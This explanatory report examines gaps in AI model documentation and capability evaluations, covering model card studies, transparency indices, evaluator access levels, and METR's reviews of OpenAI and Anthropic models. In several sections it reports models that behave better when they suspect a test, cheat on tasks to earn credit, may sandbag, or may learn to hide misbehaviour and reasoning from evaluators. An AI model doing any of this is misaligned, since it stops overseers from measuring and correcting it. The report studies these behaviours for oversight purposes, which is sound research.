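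Researchers who study documentation can avoid some of this confusion by coding the possibilities separately. *AGENT-O* (2026) rated the information in 279 papers on healthcare AI agents as present, partial, missing or not applicable for each of several topics. On governance and safety, 48 papers had full information, 176 had some and 55 had none. An audit that checked only whether a paper had any information on this topic would have passed 224 papers, although most were incomplete.

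### What developers leave out

Most large studies of model cards use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search of the 32,111 cards found a section on training in 74.3% of them, but sections on limitations in only 17.4% and on evaluation in 15.4%.

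Cards for the 100 most popular models were better, with 39% covering limitations and 47% covering evaluation. But about 89% of their limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it what the developer failed to test.

Lack of time only partly excuses missing information. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each took about 40 minutes. Downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards, so developers may benefit from writing a card. Forty minutes is enough to describe tests a developer has already run, but running the missing tests usually takes longer.

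*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest recent study. It covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. A software tool sorted the public information about each model into fixed fields. The tool found technical limitations listed for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

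The tool found documented limitations for 49% of models that cited a research paper and named their training data, compared with 7% of models that did neither. Academic habits may explain some of the difference, but the study can't show that citing a paper makes developers more candid.

The study's tool found no information on intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that 12 of 18 popular cards had at least one section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and that the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion had one on intended use. The tool almost certainly missed text that was there. Erfan and colleagues checked 100 of its outputs against the tool's own score reports, which would not reveal this kind of error. An empty field in a study of model cards can therefore be as ambiguous as an empty field in a model card.

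Smaller studies found very different rates of evaluation reporting. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found evaluation results for only 5.55% of the software-engineering models it examined.

| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Limitations in 17.4%, evaluation in 15.4% |
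| *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* | 5,027 software-engineering models | Evaluation results for 5.55% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards of varied types | Evaluation metrics in over 90%; limitations often mentioned but rarely in depth |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Limitations for 16.7%, safety-risk assessment for 9.8% |
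| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 |

These figures do not show a trend, because the researchers chose different models and counted different things. The similarity between 17.4% and 16.7% is not evidence that nothing changed in four years, since Liang and colleagues counted only models that had a card, while Erfan and colleagues counted models with more than 100 downloads, with or without a card. It seems safe to say that most shared models come without a useful account of their limits, and that popular ones do better.

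### The largest developers

Most models on Hugging Face are not dangerous, and many are hobby projects. The companies that build the most capable models publish much longer documents, but these also leave out important information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

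Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, which added indicators and covered some companies for the first time. The researchers also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did become less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not, despite having one of the highest scores.

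None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether leaked questions inflated the test scores. To meet the indicator, a developer must both measure the overlap and disclose it. A company that never measured it therefore gets the same score as one that measured it and kept the result private. This makes the index a poor guide to what a company itself knows, although it is a good guide to what the public can learn about the company.

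In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 individual test results from developers, leaderboards and other sources, and grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, test and scoring method. Of these, 96.5% were missing at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For 180 pairs of a model and a test that both developers and outside testers had reported on, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outside testers supplied 16.6%.

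Outsiders rarely check results. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests. When several organisations had used the same test and scoring method on the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. A reader who finds only one score for a model therefore has good reason to want the missing settings.

The same study found that the documentation for the typical test was 10.7% complete. However, the researchers had matched only 211 of their 635 tests to a detailed description, so the typical test had no description in their database. Some of the missing information probably exists elsewhere.

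### Making omissions visible

A reporting standard can help readers notice omissions by listing what a report should include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of 28 questions about how a developer has reported its tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The questions cover the danger each test is meant to detect, its design and grading, elicitation, the results, comparisons with human experts, and the developer's conclusions.

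STREAM also asks developers to account for some omissions. If a developer has no scores from human experts, it should explain why collecting them would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another comparison. If it withholds details for security reasons, it should show them to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. Readers can then tell whether the developer didn't run a test or can't publish the result.

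The STREAM question closest to a gap declaration is what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer settled this in advance. However, STREAM is voluntary, and a developer can follow it without listing all the missing evidence before the verdict. It also covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could answer every question well even if the test itself was bad.

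Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Two of the researchers graded most tests independently, and all three settled disagreements together. They also invited the companies to comment. Of the 23 criteria that applied, at least one report fully met 8, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, fully describing elicitation, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

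Individual tests were reported less fully than those totals suggest, because each developer did well on different criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best-reported test of Gemini met 5 of 19.

Some omissions hid important information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison was slightly unfair to the experts, who had taken a harder version of one test.

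OpenAI's report on o3 shows how a missing explanation can make a result misleading. o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test that asks for one correct answer. On a harder version, which asks for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the equal scores in the report wrongly suggested that o3 had not improved. This was not concealment, because the test's makers recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report. OpenAI later used the harder version for GPT-5 and reported the median expert's score of 22.1%.

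The study is small, and all three researchers helped write STREAM. The reports they chose were all published before STREAM existed, so the results don't show whether it improves reporting. Other developers' reports at the time were probably worse, because the chosen reports were among the most detailed available.

Reuel and colleagues use software to do something similar for a much wider range of tests. Their website lists the missing settings beside each result and explains the gaps to non-specialists in plain sentences, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. It does not rank developers or set a pass mark. This approach needs no cooperation from developers and makes omissions hard to overlook, but the software can detect an omission only if somebody has created a field for the missing information. For example, it would not flag that Heron's refusals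 might explain its low score.

### Acting on missing evidence

A developer that admits it lacks evidence still has to decide how to treat the model. OpenAI's policy on severe risks requires extra safeguards for a model with "High" biological capability, which is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it does "not have definitive evidence" that the model's reasoning version could do this, but it treated that version as High anyway and applied the safeguards.

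The model did better than the median expert on the virology test but worse at finding errors in published laboratory procedures. All five of OpenAI's main biology tests asked the model questions, and none measured how much it helped a novice, the subject of the threshold.

OpenAI says what it did because evidence was missing, which is one feature of a gap declaration that most cards lack. But when it announced its decision to apply the safeguards, it did not specify what evidence would have been definitive. It also said it mainly wanted to be ready for future updates that might make the model more capable, so a reader can't tell whether it would have applied the safeguards because of the missing evidence alone.

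Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that ordinary safeguards are enough. Anthropic also said it had ruled out a need for the next level of safeguards.

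### How consistent the default is

Behavioural tests can't set an upper limit on what an uncooperative model can do, so a developer that applied safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out a danger would have to apply every safeguard to every model. In practice, developers use the phrase "can't rule out" for only some dangers, and it is not always clear why.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI treats cybersecurity differently from biology. It says its hacking results are probably lower bounds and better elicitation could "substantially increase" them. Even so, it concludes that the GPT-5 models do not meet the threshold for High cyber risk.

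The difference may well be justified. OpenAI considered the model close to the biological threshold, whereas the main reasoning version could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. A smaller version completed one of them, in 2 of 30 attempts. But OpenAI doesn't say how much those scores might rise with better elicitation, so readers can't check whether the remaining doubt was small enough to accept.

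OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-5's "pro" setting, which uses extra computing power to work on a problem in parallel. It said it had not rerun its general safety tests in that setting because it considered results from the ordinary setting a good guide. It did measure the pro setting's performance in biology, where a small improvement might have taken the model over the threshold. This is a good way to choose which gaps to fill.

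OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology but had not done so for o3, which it released in April 2025. Yet outside testers found the two models about equally capable in that field, and o3 scored higher than GPT-5 on one of OpenAI's own tests. The evidence about capability had hardly changed, so the new classification mostly reflected OpenAI's greater willingness to act without proof. Becoming more cautious is fine, but a reader who compared only the two classifications would conclude that GPT-5 was much more dangerous.

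### Whether it is a good default

The main argument for applying safeguards without proof is that the possible harm is much greater than the drawbacks of the safeguards. Assuming safeguards would prevent all the harm from a dangerous Heron, the earlier estimate of 8.4% makes them worthwhile if that harm would be more than 12 times as bad as their drawbacks. If the developer then learned that elicitation was good, the estimate would fall to 2.6%, and the harm would have to be more than 39 times as bad. The harm from a biological attack could easily exceed either threshold, so the developer doesn't need to establish whether Heron is dangerous before applying safeguards.

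The default gives developers a reason to produce the missing evidence, just as assuming the worst about a gap does. Under the opposite default, a developer could avoid safeguards by testing badly.

However, the incentive may weaken once the safeguards are in place. A developer that expects its next model to need them anyway has little reason to find out whether the current one does. The public may then never learn when models crossed the threshold. The safeguards also burden legitimate users, for example when a model refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's ordinary question.

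A more serious objection is that this default usually leads developers to release the model with safeguards rather than delay it. The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, instead of showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and evidence for that may be missing too. If Heron's developer cannot rule out that Heron can break into networks, and also hasn't tested whether attackers can get round its refusals, releasing Heron with those safeguards still leaves a gap in the evidence.

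The default is also easiest to follow when suitable safeguards already exist. At a higher threshold for which nobody has built safeguards, a developer that could not rule out the danger would have to hold the model back. Commercial pressure would then give the developer a strong reason to decide that it could rule the danger out after all.

Developers could make their decisions easier to check by stating how far a model's score is from the threshold and how much the missing evidence could change that score. Heron scored 5 against a threshold of 10 but refused 14 tasks, so its developer cannot rule out a score above the threshold. If Heron had refused only 3 tasks, its score could have risen to no more than 8, and the developer could have ruled out refusals as a reason to doubt the result. The developer would still have had to estimate how much weak elicitation could have lowered the score,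 which is much harder.

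## Capability evaluations with incomplete access

A developer can try to estimate how much weak elicitation lowered a model's score, because its staff know how they trained the model and what helps it perform well. An outside evaluator who can only send questions and read the answers knows neither. Most outside evaluators get somewhat more access, but they still have to assume a good deal. METR has published unusually detailed accounts of what it assumed and why.

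### What an evaluator needs besides the model

To find out how many of the 14 refused tasks the imaginary model Heron can solve, an evaluator could test a version of it without safety training. For the 21 tasks that Heron attempted and failed, the evaluator would need the reasoning text that Heron wrote before answering. This text may show whether Heron got stuck, gave up early or failed on purpose.

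Facts about training help the evaluator decide how much to trust Heron's scores and reasoning text. A low score is more credible if the developer removed material on network intrusion from the training data. The reasoning text is weaker evidence if training encouraged Heron to leave some of its reasoning out.

The evaluator also needs advice on elicitation, including which settings and scaffold suit the model. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and a bad one can make a capable model look weak.

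Finally, evaluators need time to do all of this. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or rerun ones that went wrong. If Heron's evaluators discovered on the fourth day that their software had been cutting the model off early, they might have to report the flawed scores or none.

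### Three levels of access

The same paper, published in January 2026, proposes three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can hope to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, reasoning text, versions without safety training, a switch for the safety filters | Topics in the training data, the developer's statements about its own tests; at least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
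| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each piece of output | A detailed description of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Roughly how capable the model is after serious elicitation, and where its safeguards fail |
| AL3 | The model's internal calculations, full control over further training | The developer's full test reports, a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Whether the model hides abilities, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

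The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and AL3 when a model is much more capable than its predecessors or when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation. It argues that developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. The case for AL3 is more speculative. It relies on experiments with models whose internals are public, because no outside evaluator had yet tried this kind of access on a closed model.

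One kind of access only partly makes up for the lack of another. An evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer repeated runs, which saves time. But a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) could pass any number of ordinary tests, and a complete description of its training data might not help much in finding the backdoor. Extra information is also of little use if the evaluator has no time to read it.

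An evaluator could report "we had AL1 access" as shorthand. Readers would learn a lot from this, but not which conclusions the limited access weakened. The levels make a gap declaration easier to write, but evaluators can use them without writing one.

### Access to model internals

Apollo Research tests models for deception and is concerned that they increasingly recognise tests. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3. When they removed remarks about being tested, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only ask o3 questions could not have measured how much its behaviour improved when it believed it was being tested.

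Each kind of access Apollo asks for would support a different conclusion. The raw reasoning text can show that a model noticed a test, and helps distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake. If the text doesn't mention the test, the model may still have noticed it, because models don't write down everything. Training the model further or testing versions with fewer safeguards can reveal tendencies that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

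To detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down, an evaluator needs its activations, the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model this way, it found unwritten signs of evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. Developers can also steer a model, which means changing its activations so that it treats a test as real. This comes closest to showing how the model would behave if it suspected nothing. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

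Nobody can independently confirm with these methods that a pattern of activations means "this is a test". Another technique found signs of unwritten test awareness 16% of the time, so the apparent size of the problem may depend on the method. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion, since it evaluates models for developers and would benefit from more access. But its argument doesn't depend on the exact rates. If models sometimes notice a test without writing it down, reasoning text that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

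Apollo's most practical proposal is that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Even if the developer refuses, evaluators can find gaps in their access by asking what the internal team used and listing whatever they did not get.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR has evaluated models since 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers have given it access and free use of their models.

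One of those reports, in February 2025, concerned OpenAI's GPT-4.5. According to Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*, METR tested the model for abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and completing tasks on its own. METR said its tests could not by themselves rule out large risks. This was a frank statement about the limits of testing, but readers could not tell from it what else METR would need to do so.

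For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR wrote an assurance checklist that asked OpenAI to confirm facts METR would otherwise have had to assume. OpenAI attested, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict its own. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used software to review GPT-5's reasoning text, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

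The questions on the checklist cover gaps in METR's evidence. METR could not establish through tests alone that GPT-5 had tried, that the scaffold suited it, or that OpenAI knew of no better way to elicit its abilities, so it asked the people who would know.

### OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR published the assumptions behind its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, along with OpenAI's responses to them. METR wanted to know whether the model, or models built over the next six months, might speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control.

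Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The table below summarizes some of the assumptions METR had to make to trust the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max figure.

| What METR needed to be true | What OpenAI asserted | What METR could check |
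|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no reason to hide information | Nobody suppressed its abilities or directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning | Very little |
| The model is not much better than earlier ones at deceiving evaluators | Its measured abilities fit the computing power used to train it | Partly, by comparing its scores with the trend |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts them, and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Partly, by trying other scaffolds |
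| The model has no easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI doesn't rely on it for critical safety work | Very little |

The last column is a judgment based on METR's account of its methods. METR said it had not independently verified the statements and assumed they were true.

METR also sent the questions early. It got access to a first version of the model on 4 November, sent OpenAI the checklist on the 5th, had the most critical answers by the 10th, and shared a preliminary report on the 14th. Few AI evaluators have published such clear evidence that they asked for missing information before reaching a conclusion.

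The timeline also shows that time was short. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version under test and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. The results in the report date from after that warning, except those clearly labeled as coming from an early version.

METR also tested how its own choices affected the time horizon. It had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting them as successes raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks as well raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered even 20 hours too short for the dangers it was assessing, so its conclusion was the same whichever figure it used.

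*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the scaffolds many programmers use. METR did try Codex for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the model did considerably worse, with a time horizon of less than an hour. The comparison was imperfect because METR could not run exactly the same tasks, but it gives some reason to doubt that a popular scaffold always brings out more ability.

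### What an unverified answer is worth

If nobody checks a developer's answer about missing evidence, the answer replaces the gap with an assumption. This is an improvement because the assumption is specific, the company is on record, and an employee who knows better has a definite claim to contradict. But the evidence is still missing, and a reader who sees a table full of answers may think it has been provided.

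The earlier figures for Heron show how much can depend on the developer's reliability. Suppose the evaluator asks whether elicitation was good, and every developer with good elicitation says yes. A yes from Heron's developer then lowers the chance that Heron is dangerous from 8.4% to 2.6% if no developer with poor elicitation says yes, but leaves it at 8.4% if all of them do.

Suppose that one in four developers with poor elicitation says yes. Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 500 fail the test and have a developer who says yes, and 25 of those 500 are dangerous. The chance that Heron is dangerous is then 5%, at which the developer's policy no longer allows release. The developer can therefore release Heron on the basis of an unverified yes only if fewer than a quarter of developers with poor elicitation would give the same answer.

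A company that has never found a better scaffold can truthfully report that it knows of none, even if one exists. OpenAI's statement that there was "no known evidence" against METR's core results is limited in the same way, because its value as evidence depends on how hard OpenAI had looked.

Assumptions can also fail together. METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning and found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose. The software that helped with this search had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. But the transcripts are good evidence only if training did not teach the model to hide such thoughts. METR relied on OpenAI's assertion that it did not, and acknowledged that its evidence on this point was weak. If the assertion were wrong, the transcripts would also lose much of their value.

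The obvious improvement is to verify the few answers that most affect the verdict. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best one to check was probably the statement about training on reasoning text. METR could have asked to see the relevant training records or to question the engineers separately. Two weeks is too short to check every answer, but checking one would give some idea of how carefully the developer had answered the rest.

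### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) wrote in January that its updated task set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. In March, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With so few long tasks that models still fail, a handful of results can change the estimate enormously.

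METR had a second problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it reported on in June 2026. Its access was good by the standards of earlier evaluations. It had the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning text, a guide to OpenAI's own scaffold and updated answers to its questions. But METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. Cheating here means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking its rules. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

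| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the treatment implies about Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | It could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The attempts give no information either way |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks | It could have solved them all honestly |

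METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a score meant to reward honest work. But it biases estimates of ability downwards, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success biases them upwards. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

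METR was right not to consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, how cheating was treated had changed the estimate by about an hour, and every estimate was well under 20 hours. For Sol, the estimates fall on both sides of 20 hours, so METR could not have reused its earlier argument.

### Whether METR could still judge the risk

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

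The reasoning is sound in principle. With its own test spoiled, METR went back to its earlier beliefs, which were well founded. Fully automated research also requires far more than skill at long programming tasks. The trend counts against the largest figure, too. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress even at the faster recent rate of one doubling every four months. A jump that large would probably have been obvious in the other benchmarks.

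However, the trend is least helpful for the most important question, which is whether this model has broken it. METR had said of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it could not rule out such breaks, and its time horizon test was supposed to help detect them. Without a usable result from that test, METR relied largely on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR didn't give those scores in its summary or say whether anyone had checked them for the same kind of cheating. If Sol also cheated on OpenAI's tests, the scores would probably be too high, which would make the conclusion safer. But if OpenAI had counted the cheating as failure, they could be too low.

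METR was justified in saying what it believed, and it worded the claim carefully. It said it did not "believe" that Sol had reached the threshold, which is weaker than saying the evaluation had ruled this out. The evaluation therefore did not provide proof of safety before release. METR also warned readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

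The report would have been more useful if METR had separated the claims that needed the missing results from those that did not. A gap entry for Sol could read:

> We have no honest attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at several of our most informative long tasks. Without them we cannot give a reliable time horizon, and our standard figure of 11.3 hours may be much too low. We instead base our view that Sol cannot fully automate AI research on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A large break from that trend would undermine this view. We could get the missing attempts by closing the loopholes in these tasks and running them again.

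METR's summary already covers most of this, except for the last sentence. METR mentions that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second attempt might well have produced better data.

Sol also shows why a clean record can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, and a traditional evaluation before release does not provide that access.

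### Relying more on the developer

METR's evaluations of Anthropic's models in 2026 relied increasingly on what Anthropic told it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a rough upper limit on the model's abilities. It could not, because Mythos 5 did too well and METR had too few harder tasks ready. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread complicated instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR described the gaps in its evidence only in general terms, saying that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

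By September the developer's information had become the main evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, together with background knowledge of earlier models. METR used its own tests to complement these sources. This approach is reasonable when tests no longer distinguish between the best models, and 212 scores are harder to misrepresent than a few yes-or-no answers, but it meant that most of the new evidence about the model came from its developer.

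Three weeks later, METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access for 10 business days, half the minimum for the lowest of the three access levels, and used five tasks. It stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing the model's alignment.

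Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". Results can be consistent with a claim simply because the tests were too short or too easy to reveal evidence against it. METR's statement about thresholds in the same card is a good reason not to read the phrase as outside confirmation.

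Dates can also help readers judge an evaluation's worth. In its November summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It explained that these were its observations from 23 September, before it finished a study based on much more internal information, and referred readers to that study for its broader view. METR had far better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

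### Capabilities that are harder to measure

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a broader update on models' ability to do AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks to its collection, along with open-ended tasks that require judgment.

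Models did much worse on the open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff did not consider any of the new AI evaluations they asked models to design useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most of METR's earlier evidence came from tasks with checkable answers, which developers can also train models on more easily, so a long time horizon on those tasks could give too high an estimate of how well a model would do research.

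Time horizons are also uncertain for a reason unrelated to model access. METR has to estimate how long each task takes a person, and for some tasks no person succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

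This matters for anyone who compares a model with a fixed limit. If the true time horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, a measurement of 9 hours would not show that a model is below 20 hours. It matters less for judging whether models are improving as fast as before. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time. This can't be checked with the public data, so the post asks METR for the data needed.

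Open-ended tasks will still need this kind of checking. The result is easy to interpret when METR's staff find none of a model's evaluations useful, but once they find a few useful, the result will depend on who the graders were, how strict they were and whether they knew a model had written the evaluations. Collecting enough independent grades to settle those questions could easily take longer than the 10 business days METR had with Opus 5.5.

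## Outside reviews based on confidential evidence

Developers hold records that would answer many questions an evaluator cannot settle by testing a model. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read some of these records while reviewing its risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe is low. This gives METR evidence it would otherwise lack, but the public can't see much of what METR read. Readers have to take more on trust in METR's deepest review so far than in any of its others.

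### What the reviewer lacks and what the reader lacks

Suppose an outside reviewer asks Heron's developer for its elicitation records and for a version of the model without refusal training. The developer shows the reviewer the records in confidence but won't share that version of the model. Neither the reviewer nor anyone who reads the review knows whether Heron can solve the 14 tasks it refused. The reviewer knows from the records that elicitation was good, but readers have to take the reviewer's word for it.

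For the reviewer, those records lower the chance that Heron is dangerous from 8.4% to 2.6%. The reader's figure depends on how often this reviewer would approve poor elicitation. If that happens one time in ten, and the reviewer always recognises good elicitation, the reader should put the chance at 3.7%. The same calculation gave 5% for a developer who would wrongly say yes one time in four. An outside reviewer is useful to readers only if it is less likely than the developer to wrongly say yes, whether from bias or lack of skill.

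A review should list these two gaps separately because they have different remedies. Giving the reviewer better access would settle the question about refusals, but it would not help readers who doubt the reviewer's opinion of the elicitation. Those readers need the records to be published or a second reviewer to read them.

### How a redaction statement works

A redaction statement tells readers how far a review depends on material that the developer removed. A good one for Heron might read:

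> The developer removed two passages from this review. One names a supplier and does not affect our conclusions. The other describes how the developer's staff prompted Heron during the intrusion test. Our view that elicitation was good and our estimate of 2.6% both depend on that passage. Without it, our estimate would have been 8.4%.

The last sentence is the most useful, because it gives a reader who distrusts the reviewer a figure to fall back on.

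The reviewer needs the developer's permission to write any of this, because a developer that can redact a review could also redact any mention of the redactions. For the reviews METR published in November 2026, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. This was in line with the approach to transparency METR had set out in October.

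A redaction statement covers only what the developer cut from the text, not evidence the developer never showed the reviewer. A reviewer who saw nothing confidential can truthfully report no redactions, so readers also need a description of the reviewer's access.

### The first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began the official review on 20 August and published it on 28 October. It read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, as it had done with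 OpenAI for GPT-5.

One answer on that checklist turned out to be unreliable. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning text. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. Anthropic seems not to have known about the problem, and it might not have found out if METR had accepted the answer.

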